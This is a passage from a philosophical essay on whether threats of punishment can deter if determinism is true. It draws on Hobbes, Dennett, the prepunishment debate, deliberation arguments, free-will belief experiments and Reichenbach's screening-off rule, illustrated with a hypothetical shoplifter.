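Some philosophers who accept all this still think that determinism leaves us subject to fate. Russell (2017), in *Compatibilist-Fatalism*, distinguishes two senses of "fate". People are subject to "contributory-fate" if their deliberation makes no difference to what happens, and to "origination-fate" if their character and conduct ultimately have sources outside them. Determinism doesn't imply the first, but Russell argues that it does imply the second, and that compatibilists ought to find this troubling. Even if he is right, only contributory-fate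 would stop a threat from working. Carl's dislike of losing money may come entirely from his parents, but the fine will work on him just as well.

### Hobbes's executed thief

Hobbes, in *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, answered Bramhall's charges about punishment with an example. The law forbids stealing on pain of death, but a man is tempted so strongly that he necessarily steals, and he is executed. Hobbes argues that the punishment deters others from theft and shapes their wills to justice, by which he means keeping the law. He concludes that to make a law is to make "a cause of justice".

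The thief and the neighbours who watch him die are equally subject to necessity, but they act differently because different causes affect them. Hobbes thought an action is made necessary by the sum of everything that contributes to it, so that it could not happen if any part were missing. The thief's causes included a temptation stronger than his fear, while a neighbour's include the memory of the hanging. Hobbes compared the last judgement before an action to the last feather that breaks a horse's back, which does so only because of the load already there. A threat can have the same effect on a decision. If Carl puts the risk at 24%, his expected penalty is £48 and he steals, but at 26% it is £52 and he doesn't.

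Hobbes's case is helped by his simple account of deliberation as an alternation of hope and fear. He thought animals deliberate too, as when a horse shies at a strange figure in the road, then comes on again to avoid the spur. He also thought that people who act from fear act voluntarily. A man who throws his goods into the sea to avoid drowning does so willingly, though Hobbes wouldn't call the act spontaneous. By that standard, someone who obeys the law only for fear of the gallows has still chosen to obey it.

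Hobbes put the point about deterrence as a question and gave no evidence that hangings reduced theft in his own day. He didn't need any to answer Bramhall, because showing one way punishment might work is enough to refute the claim that it *must* be vain. He also wrote that the law aims to make the offender and other people just "that else would not be so". The idle argument leaves out this counterfactual, that they would not be just without the law. An execution can have this effect only on the other people.

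Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, developed a similar view in the 1930s. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will A Pseudo Problem* that Schlick thought the question of free will arose from vagueness about words such as "freedom" and "determinism". He regarded punishment as a way of giving motives to the offender and to anyone else who might do the same thing. The person to hold responsible is then the one on whom a motive has to act to prevent the deed. The causes of a theft may include the thief's great-grandparents and the state of the world a thousand years ago, but a threat cannot change either. This seems right as an account of where a threat has to be aimed, though it leaves open whether responsibility involves anything more.

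The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes put the idea more brutally. He imagined telling a man he was about to have hanged that the crime was no doubt inevitable for him, but that the state proposed to sacrifice him "to make it more avoidable by others". Carl's example shows what "more avoidable" can mean if determinism is true. When he believes the risk is 10%, he resists temptations worth up to £20, and when he believes it is 30%, he resists temptations worth up to £60, so he would avoid stealing in a wider range of situations.

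However, Holmes conceded too much to the condemned man. The crime was inevitable only given everything that came before it, including what the man believed about the risk of being hanged. He too might have held back if he had thought that risk was higher. Holmes added that the law must keep its promises, and the five steps suggest why. If courts stopped carrying out the law's threats, people would eventually stop believing them.

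Hobart accepted the same forward-looking aims but was much less confident that prisons achieved them. He wanted justice to secure restitution, keep the offender from repeating the act and make others less likely to commit it. He described punishment as a way of influencing people that is "justified by effectiveness alone", and thought it often made criminals more set in their ways. He believed that human choice is determined, at least so far as it is free, and he attributed a punishment's failure to the punishment itself.

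### Avoiding a theft that was never going to happen

If the threat worked on Carl, it prevented a theft that, given determinism, was never going to happen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett addresses this puzzle in *Freedom Evolves*. According to Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006), his argument begins with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game's world is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules and the starting pattern determine every later pattern.

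In this world, a "glider" is a group of five cells that travels across the grid, and an "eater" is a pattern that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. People who design patterns for the game look for ones that can dodge, deflect or survive collisions. Dennett concludes that a deterministic world can contain avoiders, and that some harms there are therefore avoidable.

An imaginary opponent in the book objects that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't. Dennett answers with the example of a baseball that you see coming and duck. It was "never really going to" hit you, because seeing it made you duck. Likewise, Carl's theft was never going to happen, because the guard's presence deterred him.

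An eater doesn't weigh anything up, so the game shows only that avoidance doesn't need an open future. Steward also objects that people who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean that whatever happens had to happen. They don't mean to include events that never happen, like being hit by a baseball you dodged. Dennett can say that things could have gone otherwise, but only by considering situations slightly different from the actual one. With conditions exactly as they were, only one future was possible, and in that sense it was inevitable. Steward argues that people who worry about freedom want to know what they could have done in the actual situation.

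Steward may well be right about freedom, but lawmakers want to know what Carl would do if conditions were slightly different, because they can change the conditions by hiring a guard or raising a fine. If Carl steals when the chance of being caught is 10% but not when it is 30%, his theft is avoidable enough for their purposes.

### Why the penalty has to depend on the act

A child who puts a hand into a flame gets burnt and avoids flames afterwards. Hobart used this as an example of natural deterrence. The child learns because touching the flame causes the burn. If children who stayed away from flames were burnt as often as those who touched them, the burns wouldn't teach any child to avoid fire.

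The same goes for fines. Suppose the shop will have Carl fined £200 whether or not he steals. He will be £200 worse off either way, and if he steals he will at least have a drill. The threat therefore deters him only if stealing adds to his risk of a fine. If he thinks he has a 30% chance of a fine if he steals and none if he doesn't, stealing adds £60 to his expected fine. But if the guard is so careless that an honest customer has a 10% chance of a fine, stealing adds only £40, and Carl steals the drill. So the threat to the guilty is weaker when the public knows that innocent people are at risk too. Hobbes seems to have seen this, since he said that punishment shapes people's wills when it falls on those who do voluntary harm "and none else".

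A debate about "prepunishment", or punishing people before they offend, illustrates the point. Christopher New started it in 1992 by arguing that prepunishment could be permissible. Most participants on both sides assumed that it would deter as well as ordinary punishment. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* argues that this assumption is wrong.

The paper imagines a company, MegaTech, that lets its staff into the vault on Fridays to collect their own pay. On Monday the company predicts, very reliably, who would steal on Friday, and fires them. Suppose an employee called Nina would never steal if there were any risk of punishment. If she reached the vault on Friday, she would have nothing to lose, because the company would already have fired her if it were going to. She would therefore take extra money. The company predicts this on Monday and fires her, so she never reaches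 the vault. A weak system that caught and punished a few thieves afterwards would have deterred her.

Nina obeys rules grudgingly, meaning she wouldn't keep them without the threat. The threat of prepunishment makes no difference to people who would be honest anyway, or to people who steal whatever the risk. The paper argues that this threat would turn people like Nina into people who would steal, and that they would then be punished for it. They could escape punishment only by coming to want not to steal, or by arranging in advance never to have the chance.

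Prepunishment could still deter people from taking an earlier step toward a crime. The paper describes a man called John who would murder his ex-wife if he had a gun. If the authorities make their prediction before he decides whether to buy a gun, his decision cannot change it. If they make it only after he has bought one, he has a reason not to buy one.

In a mixed system, some people face punishment beforehand, and some of those the authorities miss face it afterwards. Suppose the penalty in each case is a £200 fine. The percentages below come from the paper, and the last two columns apply them to Carl.

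| Chance of punishment beforehand | Chance afterwards, if missed | Overall chance for someone who would steal | Expected penalty at the shelf | Does Carl steal a £50 drill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | £100 | No |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | £20 | Yes |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | £160 | No |

The last two systems punish the same share of would-be thieves, but only one of them deters Carl. By the time he is at the shelf, his choice can affect only his chance of being punished afterwards.

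Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, defends prepunishment in principle and thinks it can deter a little more than this suggests. His argument depends on what people can infer from not having been punished. Suppose, for illustration, that of everyone who would commit a certain theft, the police could convict 10% either before or after it, 40% only before and 10% only after, and could never convict the other 40%. If the law allows punishment only afterwards, Carl thinks he has a 20% chance of being fined. His expected penalty is £40, so he steals.

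Now suppose the police also punish in advance the 40% whom they could only catch in advance. Carl is at the shelf and nobody has fined him, so he isn't one of them. The police will catch a third of the remaining 60% afterwards, or 20% of the original total. His expected penalty rises to about £67, so he leaves the drill alone.

Kaiserman points out that this doesn't justify punishing anyone in advance, because the police could instead write to the people in the 40% to tell them that nobody will be able to punish them afterwards. Carl would notice that he hadn't received a letter and draw the same conclusion. In Kaiserman's view, the real deterrent value of prepunishment comes earlier, when it gives people a reason not to keep bad company or nurse a grudge, and gives parents a reason to keep their children busy. As in the case of John and the gun, the threat works on choices made before the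 prediction, because the penalty still depends on them.

Nina's reasoning, however, assumes that there is no point in heeding a threat once the decision about her punishment has been made. Philosophers argue about this assumption in connection with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. On some theories of rational choice, Nina should leave the money alone, because being the sort of person who does so keeps her from getting fired. But causal and evidential decision theory, two leading theories, both imply that she should take it.

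Either way, determinism isn't why MegaTech's threat fails on Friday. If the company catches thieves afterwards, Nina's choice is just as determined, but she doesn't take the money.

### If the brain does all the work

A different objection concerns steps 3 and 4. When Carl reads a sign about the fine, light strikes his eyes, nerve cells fire, and his muscles either move to pick up the drill or don't. If these physical events fully explain what he does, his thinking and his fear seem to play no part. They may be a by-product of his brain activity, as a steam whistle is a by-product of the engine. On this view, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism, Carl feels himself weighing up the fine, but the weighing has no effect on what he does.

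The by-product view is a claim about minds and bodies, and it could be true or false whether or not determinism is true. Suppose that chance plays a part in physics, and that the state of Carl's brain gives him only a 70% chance of leaving the drill. On the by-product view, his brain alone fixes the 70%, and his fear adds nothing. Determinism would be false, but the objection would be just as strong. There could also be a world in which fear itself moves people's hands, in addition to anything their nerve cells do, and always does so according to strict laws. In that world, determinism would be true and the by-product view false.

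Hobart considered the possibility that strict physical law governs every movement of the human body. He thought that a mental struggle would then accompany a physical struggle in the brain, and that the outcome would depend on the physical one. In his view, the two together are the cause, with the mental struggle as one side of it. Someone who holds the by-product view would reject this last claim but could still accept that the outcome depends on the physical struggle, and that is enough for deterrence to work.

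Even if the by-product view is true, the threat still prevents the theft. If the shop posts the fine on two signs, one in English and one in a language Carl doesn't know, the English sign changes his brain in ways the other can't, because his brain can process English. The brain change that accompanies believing in a 30% risk leads him to leave the drill, just as the change that accompanies believing in a 10% risk leads him to take it. The number of thefts is therefore the same as it would be if the by-product view were false.

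It would no longer be strictly true that Carl left the drill because he was afraid. A state of his brain would have caused both his fear and his leaving. We would have to say that deterrence works through the brain states that produce fear, rather than through fear itself, as people usually think. That would be a large change in how we understand ourselves, and it might matter a great deal to whether anyone deserves praise or blame, but a legislator deciding whether to raise a fine could ignore it.

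Someone might claim that information about penalties never reaches the part of the brain that controls what people do, and that people make up their "reasons" afterwards. If that were true, threats would be useless whether or not determinism is true. Unlike the by-product view, this claim has consequences anyone can check. For example, it implies that drivers won't slow down when they see a speed camera.

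## Can someone who believes in determinism still weigh a threat?

Carl, the shoplifter in the hardware shop, compared the fine with the value of a drill without wondering whether his choice was already settled. Now suppose he believes in determinism, and so thinks the past has already fixed whether he will steal. Some philosophers think he can't then weigh the fine against the drill without contradicting himself. If they are right, threats might deter people in a deterministic world but fail to deter those who believe in determinism.

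### Why deliberation seems to need open options

The American philosopher Richard Taylor turned this point into an argument against determinism itself. Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, sets it out in four steps:

1. People sometimes deliberate about their own future acts.
2. Nobody can deliberate about an act of their own that is knowable in advance.
3. Determinism would make every act knowable in advance.
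4. So determinism is false.

Step 3 wrongly assumes that determinism implies predictability. Step 2 is also flawed. *Fatalism and Deliberation* (1988) compares reasoning of this kind with a similarly mistaken argument that nothing determines scientific discoveries. According to that argument, nobody can discover what people already know, but if earlier events determined every discovery, someone could predict each one and so know a thing before anyone had discovered it. This confuses what someone could know with what someone does know. Perhaps a perfect forecaster could have known about penicillin in 1900, but nobody did, so Alexander Fleming could still discover it in 1928. Likewise, Carl can think over the theft as long as he hasn't already worked out whether he will commit it.

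The paper's bolder main claim is that every argument that fatalism makes deliberation pointless contains a fallacy. This is easy to accept if fatalism means only that people are powerless to do anything other than what they do. Carl might be powerless to leave the drill and still take it *because* he has weighed the fine and found it too small. If fatalism means that the theft will happen whatever Carl decides, weighing the fine can't prevent it, though it might have some other use, since the paper mentions in a note that a decision can have an indirect point, such as strengthening a useful character trait. Determinism doesn't imply that the theft will happen whatever Carl decides, so a determinist doesn't need the paper's main claim.

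Peter van Inwagen, another American philosopher, argued without relying on foreknowledge that anyone who deliberates between two acts thereby shows a belief that each is possible. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan, 1986) quotes his conclusion that people who reject free will contradict their own theory "with every deliberate word and act".

Two examples, both discussed in Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, support van Inwagen. Taylor imagined a soldier who knows that today's order about carrying arms has been posted and will be enforced, but who hasn't read it. The soldier can wonder whether he will be carrying a rifle, but he can't deliberate about whether to carry one. Van Inwagen imagined someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which is which. It seems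 that this person can't deliberate about which door to leave by. A determinist seems to be in the same position with every choice, believing that only one option is open but not knowing which.

### Open as far as Carl knows

Kapitan's reply begins with a hiker at a fork in the path. The hiker assumes that he would go left if he chose to and wouldn't if he didn't, and that nothing he believes already settles which way he will go.

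To treat an act as an option, a person needs more than the belief that he would do it if he chose to. Kapitan describes a woman called Nadia in an ice cream shop who believes she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she knows it would give her a rash, dislikes the taste, and believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. So she doesn't treat chocolate as an option, even though nothing would stop her from eating it if she chose it.

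The hiker can take both things for granted and still be a determinist. He may believe that something has already determined which path he will take without believing that it has determined he will take the left one. In the same way, someone at a raffle can believe that the winning ticket is already at the top of the drum without believing that it is ticket 47.

Kapitan suspects that the phrase "he does not believe that his act is determined" has misled people. It can mean that the hiker lacks the belief that something settles his going left, or that he believes nothing does. Deliberation requires only that he lack the belief that something settles it, and a determinist can lack that belief as easily as anyone else.

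In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, Caruso (2020) describes deliberating one morning about what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. This shows that a determinist can deliberate, but his opponents can still object that he did so irrationally because his beliefs conflicted.

Ignorance can't be the whole of the answer, because the person in the room with two doors doesn't know which one is locked either. Caruso therefore follows Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone has the free will that blame requires, in setting two conditions for deliberating rationally between two acts:

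- The person isn't certain that they will do either act, or that they won't, and doesn't believe that anything they are treating as settled rules either one out.
- The person believes that if they judged one of the acts to be best, they would normally do it on the basis of that deliberation, and likewise for the other.

The person in the room fails the second condition because the door they judge best may be locked. The philosopher Dana Nelkin, whom Caruso quotes, remarks that they can deliberate about which handle to jiggle but not about which door to open. Carl meets both conditions. He doesn't know whether he will steal the drill, and he can believe that he would leave it if he judged that stealing it wasn't worth the risk. Determinism doesn't make that belief false. To weigh the threat, he needs little more than to have noticed the guard.

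Not everyone accepts these conditions. In *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Widerker argues that Pereboom still can't explain what distinguishes cases where deliberating is irrational from those where he thinks it is rational. In Cohen's counterexample, Betty can press a button that gives her $1,000 or one that gives Oxfam $1,000. She is in debt but thinks the people Oxfam helps need the money far more. She also believes that somebody will have manipulated her into pressing whichever button she presses. Cohen argues that Betty meets the conditions yet can't deliberate rationally, and that ordinary determinists can't either.

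Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate rationally too. Whether she can seems to depend largely on how she imagines the manipulation. If she thinks it will push her finger onto a button whatever she concludes, she doesn't believe her judgement will decide the matter, and she is in the same position as the person in the room with the locked door. If she thinks it works by shaping how much she cares about her debts, she still has to think about the decision to find out which consideration weighs more with her.

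Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that many determinists have no problem deliberating, because compatibilists can believe in determinism and also believe that they have real alternatives. The problem arises for people who think that nobody ever has a real alternative. Suppose Skye is one of them and is choosing between a run and a swim. She believes that she can't do one of these things, but she doesn't know which. If she decides to run, then for a moment, before she concludes that she will run, she has decided on something that may, as far as she can tell, be impossible. This can last longer if, for example, she promises to visit her mother in a fortnight and suspects that she will back out. Someone who believes in real alternatives can think "I may not go, but I could", whereas Skye has to suspect that she can't go.

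Chevarie-Cossette, who has some sympathy with Skye's position, concludes that she can't deliberate entirely rationally. But he also thinks that people like Skye do go on deliberating, and should, because it is a good way of getting what they want. This is enough for deterrence. If Carl shares Skye's views, his decision to leave the drill may be slightly incoherent, but he still doesn't take it.

Some of the dispute rests on what choosing feels like. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026), a research review, describes the few experiments on this. In 2004, Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 students what they meant when they thought "I could have chosen otherwise" after a tough decision. About two-thirds meant that they would have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as another consideration coming to mind, while about a third meant that they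 could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same.

In 2013 Deery and colleagues got a different result. Their participants chose between two charities, and those who felt able to choose either one then learned what determinism is. In the version with real money, they were then asked whether determinism would mean they couldn't really have chosen differently, and their average agreement was 5.78 out of 7. The lesson on determinism may have affected how they remembered the choice. Another experiment, in which one of two buttons paid a bonus, was meant to test whether feeling able to choose either option is just uncertainty. But the researchers asked participants whether they knew which button paid, while Kapitan's account concerns whether they knew which button they would press.

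Most people may feel free in a way that determinism rules out. If determinism is true, that feeling is an illusion, but it doesn't stop anyone from comparing two charities, or a drill and a fine.

### Does anybody deliberate in a determined world?

Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, make a more radical claim. They argue that if determinism is true, nobody deliberates, whatever they believe about determinism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

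1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature determine every mental event.
2. Deliberation is an extended process in which a person weighs options and finally chooses one by their own extra effort.
3. It is active, something a person undertakes rather than undergoes.
4. In a determined world, nobody starts or controls their own mental processes.
5. So in a determined world, nobody deliberates.

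On this view, Carl at the shelf is just an "arena" in which thoughts about fines and drills take place, and it only seems to him that he is weighing them. Pećnjak and Anić think he could deliberate perfectly well if determinism were false, even if he mistakenly believed in it.

Pećnjak and Anić test their view on an example from Levy's *Determinist deliberations* (2006). Sally is in a room with two doors, one locked and one unlocked. A predictor who is never wrong has predicted which door she will choose, and that door is the unlocked one. Levy thinks that she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on her deliberation. Pećnjak and Anić answer that she might as well grab a handle without thinking, since the door she goes for is bound to be the unlocked one.

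They are right that Sally has no need to think, but only because the example gives her no reason to prefer either door. If there were a hot bath behind one door and a wasps' nest behind the other, she would be foolish to choose at random, even though the predictor would be just as reliable. Carl's choice is like this, because one of his options carries a risk of a £200 fine.

The argument also depends on what "control" means in step 4. In an ordinary sense, a pilot controls a plane if it goes where she steers it, even if her training fully explains how she steers. For Pećnjak and Anić, control requires that a person can begin a chain of causes that nothing earlier settles. If deliberation requires that by definition, there is none in a determined world. But they accept that a train of thought would have ended differently if the initial state of the world or the laws had been different, and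 they deny that their view amounts to logical fatalism. So nothing they say rules out a fine affecting where Carl's train of thought ends.

*Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) describes how a chess program works through different possible futures and picks one, although its behaviour is fully deterministic. If an opponent threatens its queen, the program will often play a different move than it otherwise would. The threat affects the move, whether or not we call this process deliberation.

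### Telling Carl what he will do

Rational deliberation seems most at risk when someone already knows what they will do. According to Pereboom, a person who is certain of doing something can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up a similar view as "deliberation crowds out prediction." In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he allows one trivial exception, that a deliberator can be sure of choosing exactly one of the options.

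People sometimes seem to deliberate about an act they already believe they will do. Chevarie-Cossette describes a chess novice whose teacher has told her to castle. She knows that she will, but she wants to see why it is a good move before she decides on it. Kapitan describes a Mr Hawkins, who decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him. At 2.44 p.m., with his mind on business, he starts wondering whether to play golf instead. A minute later the secretary reminds him and he readily agrees, which suggests that he had intended to go bowling, and believed that he would, all along. Knowing what they will do may prevent people from deliberating only while they have it in mind.

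Now suppose that a forecaster whom Carl trusts completely tells him at the shelf what he is about to do. To be reliable, the forecast has to come true *after Carl has heard it*, and hearing it may affect him. *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* points out that an agent can undermine a prediction by choosing to do the opposite. Call the forecast p, and call what Carl does on hearing it f(p). The forecaster can tell Carl the truth only if there is a forecast for which

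f(p) = p.

Whether there is one depends on what Carl is like.

| Carl | If told "you will steal" | If told "you won't steal" | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the fine, thinks the risk is 10% | Steals | Steals | "You will steal" |
| Weighs the fine, thinks the risk is 30% | Doesn't steal | Doesn't steal | "You won't steal" |
| Always does the opposite | Doesn't steal | Steals | Neither |
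| Gives in to forecasts | Steals | Doesn't steal | Either |

If Carl weighs the fine, the guard at the door determines which forecast of his behavior can come true. Telling him truthfully that he won't steal doesn't show that the guard is useless, because the forecast is true partly because of the guard. If Carl always does the opposite of what he is told, the forecaster may still know what he will do, but telling him would make the forecast false. If he gives in to forecasts, the threat stops affecting him, because he stops thinking about the fine as soon as he hears what he will do. That weakness is a fact about Carl, and he might have it even in a world where chance plays a part.

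Nobody gives thieves forecasts like these. A probation officer could at most tell a man that many people with his record offend again, so as far as the man knows, he could still either reoffend or not.

### Alexander's argument from risk

Even if a determinist can deliberate, believing in determinism might still be bad for people. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around 200 CE, made this objection to the Stoics. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, finds most of his objections unconvincing. In two versions of the idle argument, Alexander claimed that deliberation would be useless if determinism were true, because we would do the same thing without it, and that people who believed the Stoics would give up anything that takes effort. Chrysippus's reply, that our deliberations are fated along with their results,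 answers both.

Hildebrandt thinks that another of Alexander's arguments escapes this reply. Suppose we can't tell whether determinism is true. Which mistake would be safer?

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| People believe it | They are right | They may grow lazy, and fail to do good things that they could have done |
| People disbelieve it | They are wrong in words but not in deeds, because they do what they were always going to do | They are right |

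Alexander concluded that philosophers should take the less dangerous road and lead others along it. The argument is about prudence and has no bearing on whether determinism is true. Scholars have compared it to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because of what one stands to gain or lose. Hildebrandt calls it half a wager because Alexander counts only the risks of each belief, not the benefits.

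The argument depends on belief in determinism making people lazy. Alexander thought it would, because they would fall for the idle argument. Hildebrandt doubts that many people would fall for it after hearing Chrysippus's reply, but this may be optimistic, since many people in the French-fries study mistook determinism for something else. Hildebrandt adds two better reasons why determinists might become lazy.

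People who believe in determinism may decide that they aren't the ultimate source of their actions, and so can't be to blame for what they do. This might well weaken their conscience. It is less clear why it would weaken their fear of punishment, since a thief who no longer blames himself still has to pay a £200 fine if he is caught.

The other argument comes from the scholar Tad Brennan. If a child is drowning, you can't know whether your help is needed, since someone else may save her or she may catch hold of a log. Brennan argues that if the outcome is already set, you can't make her survival more likely, so there is no sense in choosing the act most likely to save her. But a probability can also describe our uncertainty about an outcome that is already set. Drowning children survive more often when somebody pulls them out than when they have to find a log, and determinism gives no reason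 to ignore this.

The table also has a flaw. Alexander counts a false belief in free choice as harmless in a determined world, because people there do what they were always going to do. By that reasoning, laziness would be harmless there too, but Hildebrandt points out that people who correctly believed in determinism might still leave good things undone because of their belief. If beliefs can do harm in a determined world, so can a false belief in free choice, for instance by leading a court to pass harsher sentences than do any good. To compare the risks, we have to know how each belief affects behaviour.

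### Experiments on losing belief in free will

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler ran the first experiments on this in 2008. In one, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. In another, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will. In both, those who had read the case against free will believed in free will less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

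The study was influential. Later experiments suggested that weakening belief in free will makes people more aggressive and prejudiced, and less helpful and cooperative. Some psychologists warned scientists to be careful about how they present doubts about free will to the public.

*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, a 2020 paper by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, reported five studies that used the same materials as Vohs and Schooler or very similar ones and mostly failed to reproduce their findings. The studies had 162, 283, 268, 804 and 982 participants, and four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had publicly committed to a plan beforehand. Another team checked whether a difficult text and an unreliable questionnaire had caused the earlier failures, but using an easier text and a better questionnaire with 621 participants made no difference.

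Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). The unpublished work matters because journals tend to prefer positive results. The researchers considered three explanations for the failed replications: the replications had missed a real effect, texts and statements can't change people's beliefs about free will, or they can change those beliefs without changing behaviour. The evidence favoured the third. Arguments against free will lowered belief in it and raised belief in determinism, but the researchers found no evidence that these arguments affected behaviour. The magazine Nautilus described the effect on people's ideas as small and temporary.

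The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2018), in *Contrary to popular psychological theory*, reported a similar result outside such experiments: people who believed in free will were no more generous or honest than those who didn't. In 2023, *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* still addressed why the findings conflict. One difficulty is that a researcher who gives people a text and then a cheating test has to assume that the text changes what they believe and that the test measures dishonesty.

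Little evidence supports the fear that reading about determinism makes people behave badly. The same evidence is weaker when applied to convinced determinists, because reading a book by Crick for a few minutes shifts most people's beliefs only slightly, and a slight shift may be too small to affect behaviour even if a lifelong conviction would. The texts also argue against free will, which is different from explaining determinism. Someone who misreads them as saying that decisions have no effects may react quite differently from someone who doesn't.

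### What nobody measured

None of this shows how people who doubt free will respond to the threat of legal punishment. The cheating tests didn't threaten anyone with a fine or an arrest. Genschow and colleagues list effects from earlier research that range from cheating and prejudice to gratitude and the sense that life has meaning, but they don't include obeying a law for fear of a penalty. One study on the list found that weakening belief in free will made people take fewer risks, which would help deterrence if the finding held up.

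Even a proven rise in cheating wouldn't show that people had become harder to deter. To test that, a researcher would have to vary both the text that people read and the penalty they face. Suppose the results came out like this:

| Text | Cheat with no fine | Cheat with a £50 fine | Reduction due to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral passage | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Passage against free will | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

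In this imaginary experiment, the passage against free will makes people cheat more at both levels of penalty, but the fine reduces cheating equally in both groups. If the fine had cut cheating by only 5 points among people who read that passage, that would be evidence that doubting free will had weakened the threat.

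## If everything is determined, how does causing less crime differ from coinciding with it?

An experiment of that kind compares people who face a fine with people who don't. Anyone who accepts version (c), the argument that a threat makes no difference because the remote past already fixed what people will do, can object that the comparison doesn't show that fines reduce cheating. If determinism is true, the past settled both who would face the fine and who would cheat. The same objection applies to a country that brings in harsher penalties and then has less crime. The past fixed both the penalties and the drop in crime, so perhaps they merely coincide, as two clocks strike noon together without either making the other strike.

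### The argument in probabilities

Tom is outside the jeweller's again. Let S stand for "Tom steals" and T for "the law threatens Tom", as before, and let H stand for the complete state of the world a thousand years ago together with the laws of nature. Pr(S | H) is the probability that Tom steals, given H. If determinism is true, this can only be 0 or 1, because H either guarantees the theft or rules it out. News about the threat can't move a probability that is already 0 or 1, so

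Pr(S | H & T) = Pr(S | H).

We can't measure what the threat contributes by comparing this with the probability of theft given H and no threat. H guarantees the threat, T, so H without T is impossible, and calculating that probability would mean dividing by zero.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this pattern "screening off". Once we know H, knowing about the threat doesn't further help us predict whether Tom will steal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Reichenbach's rule is that one event causes a later one if it makes the later one more likely and nothing that happened before it or at the same time screens it off.

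The rule correctly implies that barometers don't cause storms. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm soon follows. A storm is more likely when the mercury has fallen, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the weather from the mercury, so the pressure screens off the barometer. Version (c) uses the same rule, with the state of the whole world in place of the air pressure.

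Applied in this way, however, the rule also implies that no medicine works. Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, uses an equivalent rule and illustrates it with old figures on cholera. Of 279 people who were inoculated, 3 caught the disease (about 1%), compared with 66 of the 539 who were not (about 12%). If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1800 already settled which of these 818 people would fall ill. Given that state, being inoculated doesn't change anyone's probability of falling ill, so by the rule the inoculation protected nobody.

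Suppes noticed a similar danger. Someone who has already seen the data can invent an earlier event that screens off any apparent cause they like, with "the undesirable outcome of every prima facie cause being spurious". He proposed fixing in advance which concepts may be used to describe the events that count. This would exclude the state of the whole world from a study of cholera, but without further justification the rule looks ad hoc. A row of dominoes shows what is wrong with including the whole state.

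### What the sixth domino does

Suppose ten dominoes stand in a row, spaced so that each will certainly knock over the next, and somebody pushes the first. The push can't bring down the tenth without the sixth, because removing the sixth would leave a gap too wide for the fifth to reach across. Yet by the reasoning of version (c), the sixth contributes nothing, because anyone who knows about the push and the spacing can already be certain that the tenth will fall, and learning that the sixth has fallen tells them nothing new about the tenth.

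The same reasoning would imply that the first domino causes nothing, because the push had already settled its fall, and that the push causes nothing, because something earlier had settled that. It would even imply that the state of the world a thousand years ago, which does all the causing according to version (c), causes nothing, because the state a million years ago had already settled it. Only a first moment would ever have caused anything, and if there was no first moment, nothing ever has.

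If a side row branches off at the third domino and leads nowhere, the push settles the fall of every domino in it, just as it settles the fall of the sixth. But the tenth still falls if you take a domino out of the side row. Although the push fixes the fall of all of them, the sixth helps to bring down the tenth, while the side row and the tenth don't affect each other.

Papineau (1978) makes the same point about rain. A fall in air pressure lowers the barometer and condenses water vapour. Both happen after the pressure falls and before the rain, but the condensation is an intermediate cause of the rain, while the barometer's fall is a by-product. We can't distinguish the two using a theory based only on what regularly follows what. Even if the past settled both the harsher penalty and the lower crime rate, the penalty could be an intermediate cause of the lower rate, like the condensation,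 or a by-product, like the barometer's fall.

Step 3 of version (c), that nothing later can add to something already enough to settle an act, also treats whatever is enough to settle an event as its whole cause. But a later state can be enough to settle an event without causing it. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, defines determinism so that it runs in both directions: two possible worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are exactly alike either always or never. The state of the world next year, together with the laws, is therefore enough to settle that Tom stole yesterday, yet nobody thinks that next year's world made him do it. Arntzenius, in *The Common Cause Principle*, shows that in a deterministic world, if an earlier event screens off two others from each other, some later condition does so as well, although it will usually be a bizarre condition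 on particles scattered over a large part of the universe.

### Setting the needle by hand

A person who suspects that barometers cause storms can push the needle down and see whether a storm comes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward have built theories of causation on this idea. An intervention sets one factor from outside, without changing that factor's usual causes, to see what else changes. If setting the factor this way would change the outcome, the factor is a cause of the outcome.

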